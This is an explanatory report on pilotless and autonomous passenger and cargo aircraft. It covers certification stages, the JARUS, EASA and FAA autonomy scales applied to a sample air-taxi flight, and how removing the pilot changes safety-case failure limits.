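# Autonomous passenger and cargo aircraft: autonomy levels, AI certification and oversight

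## What is being proposed, and how are aircraft approved today?

Airliners fly with two pilots at the controls, and smaller commercial aircraft with at least one. Several companies want to change that. Some are building small electric aircraft for short trips in and around cities, some are automating existing cargo aeroplanes, and some hope to fly large airliners with a smaller crew. Many new designs are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, with or without a pilot on board. US law calls the wider field advanced air mobility. The Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026) describes it as flying a few passengers or small loads over roughly 10 to 150 miles.

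Proposed autonomous aircraft differ most in who is on board and who is responsible for each decision in flight, and those differences determine what a regulator has to check.

### Four proposals

The proposal closest to service is an eVTOL air taxi with a pilot. Joby Aviation, a Californian company, has built one with six electric rotors that carries a pilot and four passengers, according to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive*. Its rival Archer Aviation is developing Midnight, which also has a pilot. Although the airframe and electric propulsion are new, a trained pilot on board still looks out of the window, talks to controllers and decides where to land.

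Wisk Aero wants to fly passengers without a pilot on board. All four seats in its Generation 6 aircraft are for passengers, and Houston Airports, which is working with Wisk on possible landing sites, says a human supervisor on the ground oversees every flight. A remote supervisor monitors one or more aircraft and can give high-level commands, such as an order to divert, but does not fly by hand. Generation 6 first flew in December 2025. According to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), Archer has owned Wisk since 1 December 2026, so one company now has both a piloted and a pilotless air taxi in development. In China, EHang already has a two-seat aircraft, the EH216-S, that flies to preset destinations without a pilot.

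Cargo developers often automate existing aeroplanes. Reliable Robotics has automated the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aeroplane, and flew it in 2026 at Albuquerque with a remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot on board, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review by the trade publication Aviation International News (AIN). Joby sent its own automated Caravan across the United States with an operator monitoring from the ground and a safety pilot on board, who Joby said touched no controls on the eastbound crossing. The helicopter operator Bristow flew Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo eVTOL, in Louisiana in late August with nobody on board.

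An airliner with fewer pilots is a different kind of project because a trained crew member stays on board throughout. Airbus has explored the idea for its A350 under the name Project Connect, in which one pilot would watch the cockpit during cruise while the other rested. Boeing's announced plans are less specific. When it agreed to sell Wisk, it kept access to the autonomy technology for its "current and next-generation commercial and defense aircraft", according to Boeing's *Archer to Shape Physical AI Future of Aerospace and Defense* (2026). Boeing could use it to improve automation for a full crew just as easily as for a smaller one.

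The US government expects the change to take about a decade. Its national strategy of December 2025, as summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), gives dates of 2027 for demonstrations and initial operations and 2035 for uses that include fully autonomous flight.

### The approvals behind a commercial flight

In the United States, a company needs a series of approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can sell seats on a new aircraft. Whether a person is on board matters much more for some of these approvals than for others.

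| Approval | What the FAA examines | Role of a person on board |
|---|---|---|
| Design (type certificate) | Structure, systems, performance and limits of the aircraft model | Large: the review covers the cockpit, the controls and the number of pilots |
| Production | Factory, staff and quality control | None |
| Individual aircraft (airworthiness certificate) | Whether this one aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly | Indirect, through the design |
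| Operator | The company's procedures, training and maintenance | Large: the rules give duties to a flight crew |
| Pilot | One person's training, skill and rating for the aircraft | Total |
| Airspace | Equipment, radio contact, clearances and routes | Large: a pilot answers controllers and looks for traffic |

The type certificate takes the longest to obtain. A developer applies with a concept, and the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of safety and environmental requirements that particular design must meet. The developer then plans how to show that the design meets each requirement, builds prototypes, and tests them on the ground and in the air under experimental certificates. The FAA reviews the results and can require a redesign, after which testing starts again. Late in the process, FAA pilots fly the aircraft under a Type Inspection Authorization. The Congressional Research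 Service estimates that the whole process takes five to nine years for a new type.

Alongside that engineering work, FAA specialists in flight operations and human factors decide how many pilots the design needs. In the United States, they have always required at least one for a passenger aircraft. The agency also limited its *Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Implementation Plan* (2023), which covers operations up to about 2028, to flights with a pilot on board. It expected air taxi companies to operate under Part 135, the existing rules for commuter and on-demand flights. The later FAA rule on pilots and operations for this class of aircraft deals with autonomous versions under a separate heading.

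A pilotless air taxi could therefore pass through the production and airworthiness stages much like any other aircraft. The other four approvals are harder. For some, the FAA would have to decide who or what takes over the pilot's duties. For the pilot certificate, it would have to decide whether the person on the ground needs one and what that person should be able to do.

### Proving that a design meets the rules

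Many modern airworthiness rules require a result but leave the method open. A rule might require that an aircraft stay controllable after one motor fails. The developer then proposes a means of compliance, which is the set of tests and analyses it will use to show that the aircraft meets the rule. These could include a bench test of the motor controller, a simulation and a flight with one motor shut down. If the FAA accepts the proposal, the developer knows which evidence will count. The FAA accepted Archer's means of compliance for its Midnight aircraft in January 2026, Gulf News reported, but Archer still had to complete the tests and analyses to prove the aircraft safe.

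The FAA also has to decide which rules apply to a new design. It can start from an existing set, such as the one for light aeroplanes, and add special conditions, which are extra requirements for a feature that regulators did not foresee when they wrote the rules. Or it can treat the aircraft as a special class and assemble a certification basis for that one design, borrowing from the rules for aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers and writing new criteria where no existing rule fits.

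For most eVTOLs the FAA chose the special class. They count as powered-lift aircraft, which rise on engine power and then cruise on wings. Joby and Archer had been working under the light-aeroplane rules until the agency changed course in 2022, which caught them by surprise, according to FLYING's *FAA Releases Powered-Lift Certification Guidance*. In its 2023 plan the FAA argued that the special class spares it a separate round of special conditions and exemptions for each novelty. (The Congressional Research Service still uses "special conditions" for the added requirements on these aircraft, so the term has a looser sense too.)

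In July 2025 the FAA published guidance that gives powered-lift developers one accepted way to certify an aircraft as a special class. It covers battery-powered aircraft that weigh up to 12,500 pounds and carry no more than six passengers. Developers may propose other ways, and the FAA may set stricter requirements for unusual designs. A four-seat pilotless aircraft could meet the weight and passenger limits, but the guidance includes requirements for the cockpit interface, and an aircraft with no cockpit needs other requirements in their place.

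The approval rules are flexible enough to cover a pilotless aircraft, but it is harder to agree on what evidence an applicant must provide. In 2023 the FAA listed "increased automation" among the technologies for which it was still defining requirements and ways to show compliance. It also noted that the industry standards it accepts for ordinary light aeroplanes might not suit the new designs.

### What replaces the pilot's eyes and judgement

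The present system relies heavily on pilots to keep clear of other aircraft. The FAA expects early air taxis to fly under visual flight rules, meaning in clear weather with the pilot looking out. Around the busiest airports, controllers separate these flights from other traffic. Around medium-sized airports, controllers separate them from aircraft flying on instruments, but pilots flying visually are responsible for avoiding one another. Elsewhere, controllers give advice and the pilot is responsible for separation. Under the 2023 plan, see-and-avoid is the primary means of separation on air taxi routes.

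With no pilot on board, equipment has to do this job, which engineers call detect and avoid. The equipment must detect another aircraft by radar, camera or radio signal, estimate where it is heading, determine whether the two paths conflict, and choose a manoeuvre that does not create a new danger. Each job of this kind in a flight is called a function, and choosing a landing site is another example.

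Developers can build a function in two ways. The first is hand-written software, in which engineers set the rules. For example, the aircraft turns right if another aircraft will pass within a given distance, and lands at the nearest open site if the battery falls below a given level. A reviewer can find the code that carries out each requirement and test it. Wisk has described its software this way, as "logic-driven, procedural-based", according to New Atlas' *Wisk Aero reveals 6th-gen autonomous four-seat eVTOL air taxi*.

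A machine-learned function learns its behaviour from data. To build one that recognises a landing pad in a camera image, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures and run a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs match the labels. The resulting function can handle glare, shadow and clutter that would defeat most hand-written rules. However, no line of code defines what a landing pad looks like, so a reviewer cannot check the function by reading it and must rely on evidence from the data, the training and the testing.

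One aircraft can use both machine learning and hand-written rules. For instance, a learned camera system can pass its findings to hand-written flight rules. The word "autonomous" is therefore a poor guide to whether an aircraft contains machine learning. Whether Wisk's aircraft contain it may become a more pressing question under the company's new owner. When Boeing announced the sale, it spoke of combining Wisk's software with ZEE, which Archer describes as an AI foundation model, a large machine-learned system meant for many uses.

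### Where air taxis stood in December 2026

As of 1 December, no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate and nobody had bought an air taxi ticket that year, according to AIN's review. The delay extends beyond vertical flight. As of March 2026, the FAA had not certified any crewed electric aircraft, according to the congressional auditor GAO.

Air taxi launch dates have slipped repeatedly. Uber's air taxi division first aimed for 2023. Joby bought the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. Joby and Archer are now targeting 2027 for early passenger flights in the United States. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) describes what each company still has to do.

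Joby made its first piloted transition from hover to wing-borne flight in April 2025. It expects FAA pilots to begin training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027 and to start their certification flights after that. Its policy chief, Greg Bowles, said this testing typically takes six to 18 months. If it began in mid-2027, it would end between late 2027 and late 2028. Joby has given no date for its type certificate.

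Archer was further behind in flight testing. In November it had not yet made a piloted transition with Midnight, but hoped to do so before the end of the year. Its FAA certificate for demonstration flights covered only runway take-offs and landings. Archer had to complete the transition and log 50 hours of flight testing before it could apply to demonstrate vertical flight.

The 2027 dates refer to limited operations. Joby's first paying passengers would fly under a federal pilot programme that lets companies run real missions before certification. Archer plans to carry passengers under a market survey certificate, an experimental approval for demonstrating an aircraft to prospective customers. It already holds one for runway flights. Ryan (2026) notes in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* that routine commercial service still requires a full type certificate. Both companies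 plan to fly with a pilot on board, while Wisk has to satisfy the same regulator without one.

### A sample flight

Suppose four passengers board a pilotless air taxi at a vertiport (a landing site for vertical take-off aircraft) on the edge of a city. They are going to another vertiport near the centre, 15 minutes away. A remote supervisor is watching their aircraft and several others.

The 15-minute trip is well within the range Wisk has promised. FLYING's *Wisk unveils Generation 6 eVTOL air taxi prototype* gives a cruising speed of about 120 knots and a range of about 90 miles with reserves. At that speed, the aircraft would cover 30 nautical miles (about 35 miles) in 15 minutes, and the real distance would be shorter because it climbs and lands more slowly than it cruises. There should be energy left for a diversion, though a headwind or an ageing battery would reduce it.

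Eight minutes after take-off, a light aeroplane that is not broadcasting its position crosses the route at the same height. A pilot might see it and turn, but on this flight the detect-and-avoid function has to find the aeroplane with its own sensors and choose a safe manoeuvre, possibly before the supervisor has noticed anything.

The air taxi returns to its route. Four minutes later the destination closes because a damaged aircraft is blocking the pad. The system now needs another suitable site that is open and within battery range, and a path to it clear of buildings and traffic. A person or an automated system must also notify air traffic control and the passengers. The supervisor could choose the site, or approve one that the aircraft proposes, if the radio link is working and no other aircraft needs attention.

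## What do the levels of autonomy measure?

During the sample flight, software turns the air taxi away from the light aeroplane, but a person on the ground may choose the new landing site. Calling the aircraft "autonomous" does not show which of these jobs a person still does, so regulators have drawn up scales for grading each job. An autonomy level is a point on such a scale and indicates how far a system performs a function without human control or supervision. The scales measure different things, so the same function can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

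### Automation, autonomy and AI

*Speaking a Common Language* (2024), from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), defines three terms that people often use interchangeably. Automation means applying technology to a task so that people have to intervene less. Autonomy is a characteristic of a system, and its level depends on how much oversight and control people keep. Artificial intelligence is the development of computer systems for tasks that typically require human intelligence.

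The CAA rejects the view that automation, autonomy and AI are stages of growing sophistication, with simple automation at the bottom and AI at the top. An autopilot that holds a set height needs no AI. A camera system that has learned to recognise landing pads uses AI, but it has hardly any autonomy if it only outlines them on a pilot's screen, because the pilot still decides where to land.

The CAA also treats autonomy as independent of how complex a task is. Software that switches on the cabin lights at dusk, with nobody able to stop it, would be fully autonomous even though the task is trivial.

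By saying that autonomy is independent of risk, the CAA means that the amount of human control over a task does not correlate with how risky the task is. A mid-air collision is just as deadly whether a pilot or a computer failed to turn. But without a pilot who might catch its mistakes, the computer has to make fewer of them. The CAA allows for this by adding that a change in human control may create new risks. A regulator cannot tell how dangerous a function is from its autonomy level, but raising the level does change how reliable the equipment has to be.

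The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI, which the CAA cites, similarly separates two problems. Autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome, and learning from data makes it hard to explain why a system acted as it did. A detect-and-avoid function that acts alone raises the problem of responsibility if it is hand-written, and both problems if it is learned. The learned camera system on the pilot's screen raises mainly the problem of explanation.

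### The six JARUS levels

The CAA took its scale from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of regulators that drafts model rules, mainly for drones. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023) set out the levels for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS) in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* and assessed the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level.

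The descriptions below follow the CAA's summary. The examples in the last column apply them to the job of keeping clear of other aircraft.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The human is fully responsible | The pilot looks out, decides and turns |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The machine gives support from outside the control loop (the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting) | A screen marks nearby traffic; the pilot decides and turns |
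| 2 | Task reduction | The machine works inside the loop and reduces the human's workload | The pilot picks a heading and software flies the turn |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine carries out the function under human supervision | Software picks the heading and flies the turn while the pilot watches |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine carries out the function and alerts the human to issues | Software does the same, and the pilot does other work until an alert |
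| 5 | Full automation | The machine is fully responsible and the human cannot intervene | Software handles the whole encounter and nobody can overrule it |

Human control falls as the level rises, but what the person gives up differs from step to step. In the example, the pilot hands over the decision at level 3, no longer watches constantly at level 4, and can no longer intervene at level 5. A single number doesn't record these changes separately, so two aircraft could both be rated level 3 for landing even if one supervisor can take over the controls and the other can only cancel the landing.

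The CAA deliberately kept the descriptions general so that its own teams and outside developers could adapt them to their work, but this means two careful people may grade the same function differently. The International Organization for Standardization's draft scale, *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, also runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how people and machines divide the work, but it covers only flight control.

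### EASA's levels for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades only systems that use AI. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) described four levels, from analysis in the background (Level 0) to advanced automation (Level 3). Its most recent detailed text is the proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, a non-binding draft published in June 2026. When EASA (2026) opened the draft for comment, it explained that at Level 3 the human user may be remote or not present at all.

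The subdivisions below come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, so the wording is not EASA's.

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information in the background. No user deals with it directly, and it has no link to a decision.
- Level 1A (augmentation): AI improves what a person perceives.
- Level 1B: AI helps a person choose a decision or an action.
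- Level 2A (cooperation): AI can choose and carry out actions that help a person reach that person's own goal. The person can override it at any moment.
- Level 2B (collaboration): the person can still override the AI, but the two pursue a shared goal, communicate and share an understanding of the situation.
- Level 3A: AI has full authority to decide and act. A person at a distance can step in when it raises an alert.
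- Level 3B: AI has full authority and no person is involved.

An assessor assigns a system to a level by asking whether a person interacts directly with the AI, then who makes the decision, then how much authority the AI has. The AI can already act by itself at Level 2, but the person remains mainly responsible until Level 3, where the AI is in charge.

These levels describe human involvement during the operation. EASA software expert Guillaume Soudain said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that people must fully oversee the design phase at every level. For Level 3, EASA's draft also includes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system monitors the operation instead of a person.

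The labels have changed meaning. In the earlier EASA scheme that Aviation Week described, a person at Level 3A supervised the system and could override it when safety or security required, while at Level 3B nobody could override it. In the 2026 draft, the person at Level 3A waits for an alert, and Level 3B depends on whether anyone is involved at all. A developer who claims to have a "3A" system should say which document's definition it is using.

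EASA also has to define AI before it can grade it. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) defined AI broadly, including machine learning, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods. According to the blog post, the 2026 draft separates AI from traditional programs in which engineers write every rule by hand. Wisk's "procedural-based" software might therefore fall outside the newer scale. A route planner that searches thousands of paths would have counted as AI in 2023, but its status under the draft is less clear.

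### Three questions from the FAA

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) instead sorts each automated task (much the same as a function) into one of four categories. Three questions distinguish the categories, and the "pilot" in these questions may be on board or remote.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
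|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Assistive automation helps with a task that the pilot performs, as a traffic display does. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches for mistakes and is ready to correct them or take over. Alternative automation needs no watching while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task where it doesn't. With autonomous automation, the pilot cannot perform the task, so the FAA requires the automation to recognise and respond properly to all possible operating conditions.

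The category also affects which skills a pilot needs. In the first three categories, the pilot must still be able to do the task by hand. That skill could be hard to maintain with alternative automation, because pilots get worse at tasks they rarely perform. Only an autonomous function could let a pilot give up the skill, and the FAA acknowledges it has no method yet for deciding which skills pilots no longer need.

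Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the FAA names four of them. Of the other four, two describe a task that neither a person nor the automation can perform, and one describes ordinary manual work. In the last, the automation performs the task and a person must monitor it but cannot perform it. This could apply to a pilotless air taxi, where a remote supervisor might have to watch every landing and be able to cancel it, but have no way to fly the aircraft.

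This arrangement counts as neither supervised nor autonomous, because supervised automation must let the pilot perform the task and autonomous automation needs no supervision. The developer could add flight controls for the supervisor, prove that the landing function is safe without supervision, or define "deciding whether to continue the landing" as a separate task that the supervisor can perform. In the last case, the FAA would have to judge whether a person on the ground can make that decision in time.

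### The conditions behind a level

A level applies only within a function's operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, airspace, routes and traffic, for which engineers have designed it. Suppose a developer designs the air taxi's detect-and-avoid function for daylight, at least three miles of visibility, and other aircraft flying below 200 knots, whether or not they broadcast their position. The light aeroplane on the sample flight would be inside that domain on a clear afternoon but outside it on the same path in evening haze.

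According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft uses an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain that describes in finer detail the conditions for the AI inside it. EASA uses both in place of tracing software line by line, which is not possible with a learned function. A reviewer can at least check that an output occurred in conditions the developer had declared and tested.

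Each function on an aircraft can have a different domain, and the aircraft can fly safely only where those domains overlap. If detect and avoid needs three miles of visibility and the landing camera needs only one, the whole flight needs three. The aircraft also cannot use an alternative pad, even one that is open and within battery range, if the landing function's domain does not cover a pad of that size or a rooftop with those winds.

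An aircraft can have a high autonomy level even if it operates only in a very narrow domain. A developer can remove human control more easily on one surveyed route in good weather than across a whole city in winter. EHang's EH216-S flies to preset destinations, which excludes many situations that a charter pilot has to handle. A traffic display that works anywhere and in any weather would rank far lower on the JARUS scale, though it may be harder to build.

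Operators can decide where and when to fly, but they cannot control the weather or other traffic. The FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside their intended limits, sometimes because nobody foresaw them, and that the pilot then has to manage with whatever is available. An autonomous function has no pilot to do this, so the developer has to make sure that the aircraft recognises when it is leaving those limits and has a safe action to take.

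### Grading the sample flight

The table below grades the jobs on the sample flight. The grades depend on the division of work in the second column, which is one plausible design among many. No regulator has ruled on these grades. Unless otherwise noted, the EASA grades are for a function that uses AI.

| Function | Division of work | JARUS | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the aircraft steady and on course | Software flies; the supervisor has no flight controls | 5 | 3B | Autonomous |
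| Keeping clear of the light aeroplane | Software turns and alerts the supervisor, who can order a diversion but cannot steer | 4 | 3A | Autonomous |
| Estimating the remaining range | Software calculates; the supervisor sees the result but cannot recalculate it | 5 | 1A | Autonomous |
| Choosing a new landing site, radio link working | Software proposes a site; the supervisor approves it or picks another | 1 or 2 | 1B | Assistive |
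| Choosing a new landing site, radio link lost | Software chooses alone | 5 | 3B | Autonomous |
| Flying to the new site and landing | Software flies; the supervisor must watch and can cancel but cannot fly | 3 | 2A | No category fits |
| Telling air traffic control | The supervisor speaks by radio | 0 | Outside the scale (no AI) | No category (no automation) |
| Telling the passengers | Software plays a recorded message; the supervisor can also speak to the cabin | 4 | Outside the scale (no AI) | Alternative |

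The classification of the range estimate varies most between the scales. Software does the whole calculation and nobody can redo it, so it is at the top of the JARUS scale and in the FAA's autonomous category. EASA would classify it by what the supervisor does with the result. If the estimate appears on a screen and only informs a person's decision, it is Level 1A. If the same calculation fed directly into an automatic choice of landing site, EASA would have to assess it as part of a Level 3 system.

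JARUS and the FAA grade the avoidance of the light aeroplane differently because they consider different powers of the supervisor. The supervisor can intervene by ordering a diversion, which keeps the function at JARUS level 4. The FAA considers whether the supervisor could carry out the avoidance, which is not possible here. Anyone who converted JARUS level 4 into the FAA's "alternative" would wrongly assume that a person could take over.

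JARUS uses "Level 0" for manual work, such as the supervisor's radio call, while EASA uses it for AI that no user sees. The CAA applies "autonomy" to the whole scale, so even a system under constant human oversight has some autonomy. The FAA reserves "autonomous" for tasks that the pilot cannot perform and does not have to supervise.

The choice of landing site takes up two rows because its level depends on whether the radio link is working. While the link works, a supervisor chooses the site, and the function is at JARUS level 1 or 2. If the link fails two minutes before landing, the aircraft has to choose alone, and the function is then at level 5. Because the developer cannot know in advance which flights will lose the link, it needs evidence that the software can choose safely without help, even if supervisors choose the site on nearly every flight.

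### One level for a whole aircraft

This 15-minute trip includes functions from JARUS level 0 to level 5, and no method of combining them into one number is satisfactory. Taking the highest would put the aircraft at level 5, but a piloted air taxi with the same range calculator would be at level 5 too. Taking the lowest would put it at level 0 because the supervisor uses a radio. An average would be meaningless because the levels are only a ranking, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. A regulator could use the level of the most dangerous function, but that would hide the supervisor's part in choosing a landing site, which affects how many aircraft one supervisor can handle.

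The FAA avoids the problem by describing the automation of tasks rather than of whole aircraft. It argues that a broad term such as "autonomous aircraft" does not help define requirements or a method of approval. It adds that even a single task, such as navigation, may need to be split up. It also separates control tasks, such as those an autopilot performs, from information tasks, such as calculating fuel, because the two need different approval criteria.

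ASTM International, a standards organisation, had already recommended a breakdown by function in place of fixed levels. This means listing each job in a flight and recording who or what does it, under which conditions, and who takes over if it fails. The FAA drew on ASTM's approach and the level schemes when it devised its categories. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, has supported both approaches. The FAA cites one of its committees for proposing levels and one of its papers for a functional breakdown.

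Breaking a flight into functions has its own weakness, because functions affect one another. On the sample flight, turning away from the light aeroplane uses energy and shortens the range, which may rule out the best alternative pad. Each function could pass its own tests, yet together they could leave the aircraft with nowhere to land. The FAA recognises that the combined complexity of many automated tasks can become a significant risk in itself, so it wants one organisation to take responsibility for the entire system, including equipment on the ground. A developer also has some freedom in how it divides the flight into tasks, as the cancelled landing showed, so a regulator has to check that division as well as the grades.

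Grading is still useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. According to the blog post, its draft gives an AI system used on an aircraft a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be, based on how much damage a failure could cause. The depth of several other checks depends on both that potential damage and the AI level. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) likewise weighs automation level against operational risk and the robustness of the technology, with detect and avoid as one example.

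The defence of levels works only if regulators also consider the consequences of failure. In the table, the detect-and-avoid function and the passenger announcement are both at JARUS level 4. The supervisor can speak to the passengers if the announcement fails, but people may die if detect-and-avoid fails. A regulator who went by level alone would ask for the same evidence for both.

The FAA accepts this use of grades too. It treats the category of automation as a significant factor in how reliable a system must be and what its pilot must know, and it also considers how critical the task is. It objects to grading the aircraft as a whole, which neither JARUS's functional method nor EASA's levels for AI systems require. Whole-aircraft labels are more common in publicity. The CAA complains that aircraft are often called "fully autonomous" to attract investors or headlines, when the design may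 still need human oversight and control. Passengers would learn more from being told that nobody on board can fly the aircraft, but that a person on the ground can order it to divert, than from any number.

### Teammate or tool

Regulators also disagree about how to describe the relationship between a person and an automated system. EASA introduced guidance on "human-AI teaming" in the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024. According to the blog post's summary, the 2026 draft uses teaming as another name for Level 2B. The term separates a system that only helps with a person's task from one that communicates with the person and shares a goal and a picture of the situation. To design a system that shares this picture, engineers have to decide what it will display, how it will signal uncertainty and how the person can correct it.

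The FAA rejects this vocabulary, including the terms "teaming" and "assistant", on the principle that "Automation is a tool, not a person". It argues that personifying a system can give designers, pilots and operators a wrong idea of what it can do. It applies the same rule to AI, which it regards as a form of automation.

The FAA's argument is plausible, but its framework offers no experiment showing that the word "teaming" changes how pilots behave. A human co-pilot who noticed smoke near the alternative landing pad would mention it without being told to look for it, whereas an automated system will report smoke only if it was designed or trained to detect it and treat it as important. A supervisor who thinks of the system as a colleague might take its silence to mean that the pad is safe.

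EASA shares the underlying concern. It warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also keeps the person mainly responsible at Level 2B. But the different vocabularies could cause problems for a developer seeking approval from both agencies, because a training manual based on EASA's terms would contain language that the FAA discourages. The developer could avoid most of these problems by listing exactly what the system detects, what it reports and when, and which decisions it leaves to the supervisor.

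## How does removing the pilot change the safety case?

After deciding who or what performs each function, a developer still has to show that the aircraft stays safe when a function fails. Engineers call the argument and evidence for this a safety case. The safety case for a conventional aircraft relies on the pilot in several places, most of which are easy to overlook because they are not quantified.

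### Severity, probability and rigour

The worse the effects of a failure, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes and limits the average probability per flight hour of each. The last column of the table below gives the development assurance level that industry standards usually attach to each class.

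| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
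| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A limit of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion flight hours, which is so rare that regulators do not expect it on any aircraft of the type during the fleet's whole life. Almost any crash of a full four-seat air taxi would be catastrophic by this definition.

Large aeroplanes must also meet the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. An aeroplane with one very reliable flight computer would break this rule if losing that computer could bring it down.

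Probability limits suit parts that wear out or break at random, but software does neither. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states, so regulators also ask how carefully the developer worked.

ANAC's *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's civil aviation agency, explains that level A, the strictest level, requires people independent of the developers to do more of the checking. Software testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself, and confirm that the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, has added no unverified code. ANAC estimates that level A costs 5 to 10% more than level B. Neither level has a corresponding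 failure rate, so level A cannot be converted into a figure such as 10⁻⁹.

### Current limits for large aeroplanes and eVTOLs

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s, about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

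10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

ANAC repeated the calculation for an eVTOL with two to six passengers. It started from a fatal accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, kept the other two assumptions, and arrived at a limit of 10⁻⁸. That starting rate is lenient, because the Brazilian and American records ANAC examined show 2 to 5 fatal accidents per million flight hours for comparable commercial flying. Those rates would give a stricter limit of between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹. But ANAC thinks an eVTOL probably has fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which would raise the limit.

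Regulators currently treat a catastrophic failure condition in these ways:

| Rules | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, large aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| EASA special condition for VTOL aircraft, flights over congested areas | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| FAA powered-lift guidance, July 2025 | "Extremely improbable", with no figure | Not stated |
| ANAC proposal, two to six passengers | 10⁻⁸ | A |

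EASA applies its stricter category to aircraft that carry commercial passengers or fly over congested areas, and aligns it with the rules for airliners and large helicopters. The FAA's powered-lift guidance, *Type Certification*, uses the same words as the large-aeroplane rule for each severity class but omits the numbers. Its general rule on systems also omits the ban on single catastrophic failures, although separate criteria require that no single failure in the thrust controls or the power supply prevent a safe landing.

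The FAA puts its figures in a separate policy. Its 2024 draft proposed 10⁻⁸ and level B for powered-lift aircraft carrying paying passengers, according to ANAC. The Air Current reported that the FAA postponed the policy to use lessons from its certification projects. The final 2026 version sets four levels based only on an aircraft's seats and weight, so the draft is no longer a reliable guide. According to The Air Current, the FAA dropped a stricter tier for flights for hire.

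A factor of ten matters once many aircraft are flying. Suppose a fleet flies a million hours a year and each aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each occurring at the maximum allowed rate. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the fleet would have one catastrophic accident every ten years on average, compared with one every year at 10⁻⁸.

Both calculations assume that systems cause only a tenth of serious accidents, a figure that comes from piloted aircraft. On a pilotless aircraft, systems do the pilot's jobs, so they will cause a much larger share. A regulator aiming for the same overall accident rate could allot more of it to systems, but would have to divide that allotment among more failure conditions, including failing to detect another aircraft and choosing a bad landing site. If systems caused 80% of accidents through 800 failure conditions, the limit for each condition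 would stay the same. Nobody knows either number for a pilotless air taxi. The FAA also warns that its limits are aids to engineering judgement, not goals for accident rates.

### Where the argument relies on a pilot

The severity classes are based partly on crew workload. A failure is minor if it gives the pilots slightly more work and major if it gives them much more. With no pilots on board, an assessor has to ask what the aircraft will do by itself, or whether a supervisor on the ground can step in. The same failure can then be rated two classes more severe.

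Pilots also recover from faults that the developer has foreseen. A developer who wants credit for this recovery has to verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that pilots will notice it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review each case, and they may need a simulator or a test flight to decide. The FAA allows the credit only if the response needs no exceptional skill or strength, and it does not accept crew action as a substitute for sound design.

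The hardest of the pilot's contributions to replace is handling events that nobody foresaw. Failure analyses do not record this contribution because they list only the failures that someone thought of. According to the FAA, traditional failure assessment methods also do not account for the range of pilot behaviour, so they miss bad responses as well as good ones.

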